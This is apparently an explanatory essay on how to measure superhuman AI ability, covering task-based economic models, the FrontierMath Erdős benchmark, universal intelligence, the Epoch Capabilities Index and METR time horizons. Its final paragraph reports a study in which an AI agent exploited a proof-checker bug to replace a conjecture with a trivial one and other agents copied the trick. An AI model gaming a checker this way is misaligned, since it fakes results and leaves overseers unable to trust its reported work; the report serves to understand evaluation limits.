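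Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, turn open Erdős problems into a formal benchmark. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Of the five AIs they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent. Epoch AI (2026) has since listed solutions to 17 of the 68, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

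How a task-based model counts Astra's two solutions depends on how it defines the task. If the task is "prove this conjecture," its weight is zero, because nobody had ever done it for pay. If the task is "work on open problems," its weight comes from mathematicians' salaries. If those salaries were $10 billion of the roughly $50 trillion that people earn worldwide, the task's weight would be 0.02 percent. AI would get full credit for the task by doing as well as a professional, so solving the other 66 problems would add nothing.

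But an unsolved problem isn't necessarily beyond human ability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduces an earlier set of open problems, raises the questions of how significant the first Erdős problems solved by AI were and how hard people had tried to solve them. A conjecture that a few people looked at for a week is very different from one that a whole field failed to resolve for 50 years. Bloom's selection helps in judging significance, but we can't learn from it how many mathematicians would have solved each problem if they had spent a year on it.

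For example, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem in the earlier set that Epoch AI had classed as moderately interesting. Epoch's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three models from different companies could then solve it at least some of the time. If several models reached the solution at about the same stage of development, it was probably only slightly beyond what earlier models could do, and a determined expert might have found it too.

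The comparison also depends on cost. At $50 an hour, $300 pays for six hours of a mathematician's time, and few mathematicians would expect to solve two of these problems at six hours each. Astra therefore looks superhuman at that price, even if a well-funded team of people could have found the same proofs. A task-based model can represent such cheap work quite well. The only proofs it represents poorly are those that people couldn't find at any price, and we don't know whether either of Astra's two proofs is one of them.

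Lean can check a proof that no person could have produced, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten earlier results that came with Lean proofs, notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. Most work has no equivalent of Lean, so even checking whether a result is correct would be much harder in law, medicine or business strategy.

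### Repairing the task framework

Defenders of task-based models have several replies, and the easiest is to count greater ability as greater output per task. The economists' models already do this when they treat one very productive AI as equivalent to many ordinary ones. This works well when people can compare better work with more work. If an AI radiologist misses half as many tumours, for example, a hospital can estimate how many extra scans or second opinions would achieve the same result. To count an Erdős proof this way, someone would have to decide how many ordinary papers it is worth. We could extrapolate from how much more employers pay the best mathematicians, but that assumes the relationship between ability and pay continues above the human range.

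Adding new tasks to the list would fix the zero weights and let the automated share start moving again. Suppose we added superhuman work, and an AI could do all the old tasks but none of the new ones. Its share would be 80 percent if the new work were worth a quarter as much as the original list, and 50 percent if it were worth the same. The result depends on how much work we add, and we would have to value work that nobody has thought of yet.

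Market prices could supply the new weights for some kinds of work, such as designing medicines that no human chemist could design. They would be less useful for proofs, which are rarely sold. Weights based on current prices could also fall just as AI became very good at a task because, as Davidson notes, the fraction of GDP paid for a task tends to shrink after it is automated. Fixed weights avoid this problem, but they can't reflect what becomes valuable later.

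A third repair is to rank tasks by complexity and remove the upper limit, as Korinek and Suh do in one version of their model. AI skill can then keep rising after it passes the human level. But in their version people can still do the most complex tasks, so the economy never reaches full automation. To represent superhuman work, the model would need tasks that only machines can do, along with an estimate of how valuable tasks become as they get more complex. The ranking is easy to extend, but nobody has data on the value of tasks above the human limit.

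Davidson replies that the strategic abilities missing from his model are plausibly correlated with things it does predict. This is the easiest fix to test today. Researchers could measure how persuasive AI systems are, plot the results against effective compute, and extend the line past full automation, assuming the relationship stays the same.

A single relationship won't cover every ability, though, so we would need a separate line for each. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, points out that AI is already superhuman in many respects and predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. Some of the abilities on Davidson's list could therefore arrive well before full automation and others long after it.

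These repairs make the task framework usable for much superhuman work, especially work that is faster, cheaper or more accurate than a person's. Each repair relies on a price, a weight or a correlation that the list of human tasks can't provide. The framework is still useful, but this is a reason to estimate those numbers separately. A forecaster who leaves them out will treat AI that is slightly better than a professional the same as AI that is better than everyone.

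### Superintelligence compared with organisations

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for superintelligence than most of the forecasters do. They define AGI as AI that is about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts in almost every area of human activity. They suggest imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The AI has to reliably outperform this group in perhaps a tenth of the time.

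The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise the standard would keep rising as people got better tools, and a large enough group could in theory pass the test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that depends less on a human baseline, in which an AI would count as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it made no difference to its performance. They decide against this definition, partly because people might use AI to extend their own abilities so far that the standard became extremely high.

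They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once:

- Developers keep scaling up computing power, models and data.
- Researchers replace today's methods with new ones.
- Large numbers of AGIs work together as companies, markets or other groups.
- AI improves the next generation of AI, which then does the same.

They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, investment 2.5 and algorithms 3, which makes 11.25 before rounding down. If the trend holds for a decade, 10 billion copies of an AI could run for every copy that can run today. They think computing power alone would be enough in theory, because an AI can treat intelligence as a search through possible explanations and plans, and more computation allows a longer search. In practice, brute-force search soon requires an infeasible amount of computation,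 so AI systems rely on built-in assumptions to narrow the search. These assumptions can eventually limit how good the systems get, however much computing power they have.

They find it hard to argue that the third route would fall short. Millions or billions of AGIs, each running far faster than a person, could exceed any human organisation even if no single copy were better than a person. This resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and a task-based model can represent it. The standard of 10,000 experts working for ten years equals 100,000 years of work, which Davidson's worker equivalents can easily express, at least for problems that a group of people can solve.

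Individual AIs might get stuck near the human level because of what Genewein and colleagues call the "abstraction barrier," and making more copies of them would not fix this. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and they may not be able to form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test, in which an AI would have to discover general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s.

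Passing that test would show that AI could match one of the best scientists in history. But a human has already done what the test requires, so we would still need another measure for any ability beyond that.

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between as effective compute grows exponentially. Part of the answer depends on the unit. If a chess program gains 242 Elo points with each tenfold increase in computing power, its rating grows linearly with the number of increases, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, roughly quadrupling each time. So when a forecaster claims that progress toward superintelligence will be slow or explosive, we need to know which scale they are using.

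### A definition of intelligence without people

Two of the report's contributors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier proposed a scale that doesn't use people at all. An agent's universal intelligence is its average performance on every task that a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more:

intelligence = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected score

K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the task, including its rules and rewards. Each extra bit halves the task's weight. The table applies this weighting to three imaginary tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. No person could do the third.

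| Shortest program | Weight | Person's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The person's total is 0.1156 and the AI's is 0.1166. Unlike Davidson's weights, these count the third task, which no human can do, but that task adds less than 1 percent to the AI's total because it is more complicated than the others. A task that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10^30 times less weight. AI could therefore become far better than people at the complicated work they care about most, and its score would barely rise.

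We can't calculate the score for any real system, because we would have to test infinitely many tasks and find K, the length of the shortest program that produces each one. We can find a short program for a task, but in general we can't prove that it is the shortest. Some of the shorter programs may still be running however long we wait, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish.

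Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because it needs unlimited computation. Researchers have designed algorithms that come closer to it when given more compute, but Genewein and colleagues say that the brute-force versions need rapidly increasing amounts of compute for equal gains in intelligence.

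The choice of programming language also affects the scores, because a task that is short to describe in one language may be longer in another. Theorists often ignore this difference because it never exceeds a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But a difference of 20 bits changes a task's weight by a factor of about a million, which could easily change which of two real systems scores higher.

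Genewein and colleagues suggest that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks that people care about now or might care about in the future. But a strict limit would invalidate many of the theoretical guarantees about AIXI. It would also require people to choose the tasks, which again raises the problem of how to weight them.

Genewein and colleagues use the measure, though not literally, to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum that extends well past people. It supports that idea reasonably well, because we can define a better agent without mentioning humans. But a forecaster can't use it to predict how far along the continuum six more orders of magnitude of effective compute would take us.

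### Benchmark scores and working time

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more practical scale with no fixed top. It uses a statistical method that Genewein and colleagues call benchmark stitching. Each AI gets a capability score and each benchmark gets a difficulty score, and the method finds the values that best fit the observed results:

expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

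The slope describes how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Because many models are tested on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167.

None of these numbers depends directly on how well people do, so the index doesn't have to stop at the human level. It does depend on having benchmarks that are hard enough. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, both chosen for illustration:

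| Capability | Expected benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 88% |
| 160 | 98.2% |
| 170 | 99.8% |
| 180 | 99.97% |

On a test of 400 questions, a model at 170 would get about one wrong and a model at 180 would usually get none wrong, so a single error in the answer key could hide the difference. Measuring models in that range requires harder questions, and in subjects where AI already matches the best experts, those must be questions no expert can answer. Sets of open problems such as FrontierMath Erdős provide such questions for mathematics, and scores on FrontierMath Erdős are low enough to leave plenty of room for measuring improvement. Nobody has built an equivalent for most other subjects.

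The index also resembles Elo in that its points have no fixed practical value. A 17-point gain raises a model's odds of answering a typical question by the same factor anywhere on the scale. That doesn't mean it raises research output by the same factor, or that the gain from 150 to 167 was as useful as the next 17 points will be.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it uses working time. An AI's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-4's horizon was only a few minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That is a limit of the test, so it isn't evidence that AI progress has slowed.

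Longer tasks would extend the range, but creating them and timing people on them is expensive. For a month-long task, METR has to find a skilled person who will spend a month on it, and probably several people to get a reliable average. In principle, we could keep lengthening the tasks until the horizon reached the standard in *From AGI to ASI*. Ten thousand people working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours, about 24 doublings from 16 hours. At METR's January 2026 estimate of one doubling every 89 days, that would take a little under six years.

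That calculation mainly shows the limits of human working time as a unit. It treats 10,000 people working side by side as one person working for 100,000 years, although each could do many things the other couldn't. The unit also fails when no person or group could finish the task, because there is then no working time to measure. And the horizon depends only on how long the task takes people, so an AI that needs five minutes for a 16-hour job has the same horizon as one that needs 20 hours.

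Genewein and colleagues think that measuring general superhuman ability is an unsolved problem, and that it could slow AI progress because developers can't easily improve an ability they can't measure. They suggest letting AIs compete with one another, having one AI set problems for another to solve, or testing how well AI can compress data, which depends on finding patterns in it. Another option is to measure real-world results, such as scientific progress or economic productivity. These results matter more than test scores, but they arrive slowly and have many causes besides AI.

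AI systems can also cheat on automated tests. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. The cheating was easy to recognise because people knew what the original problems were. If an AI had set the problems too, and no person fully understood them, it would be much harder to tell whether a perfect score was genuine.
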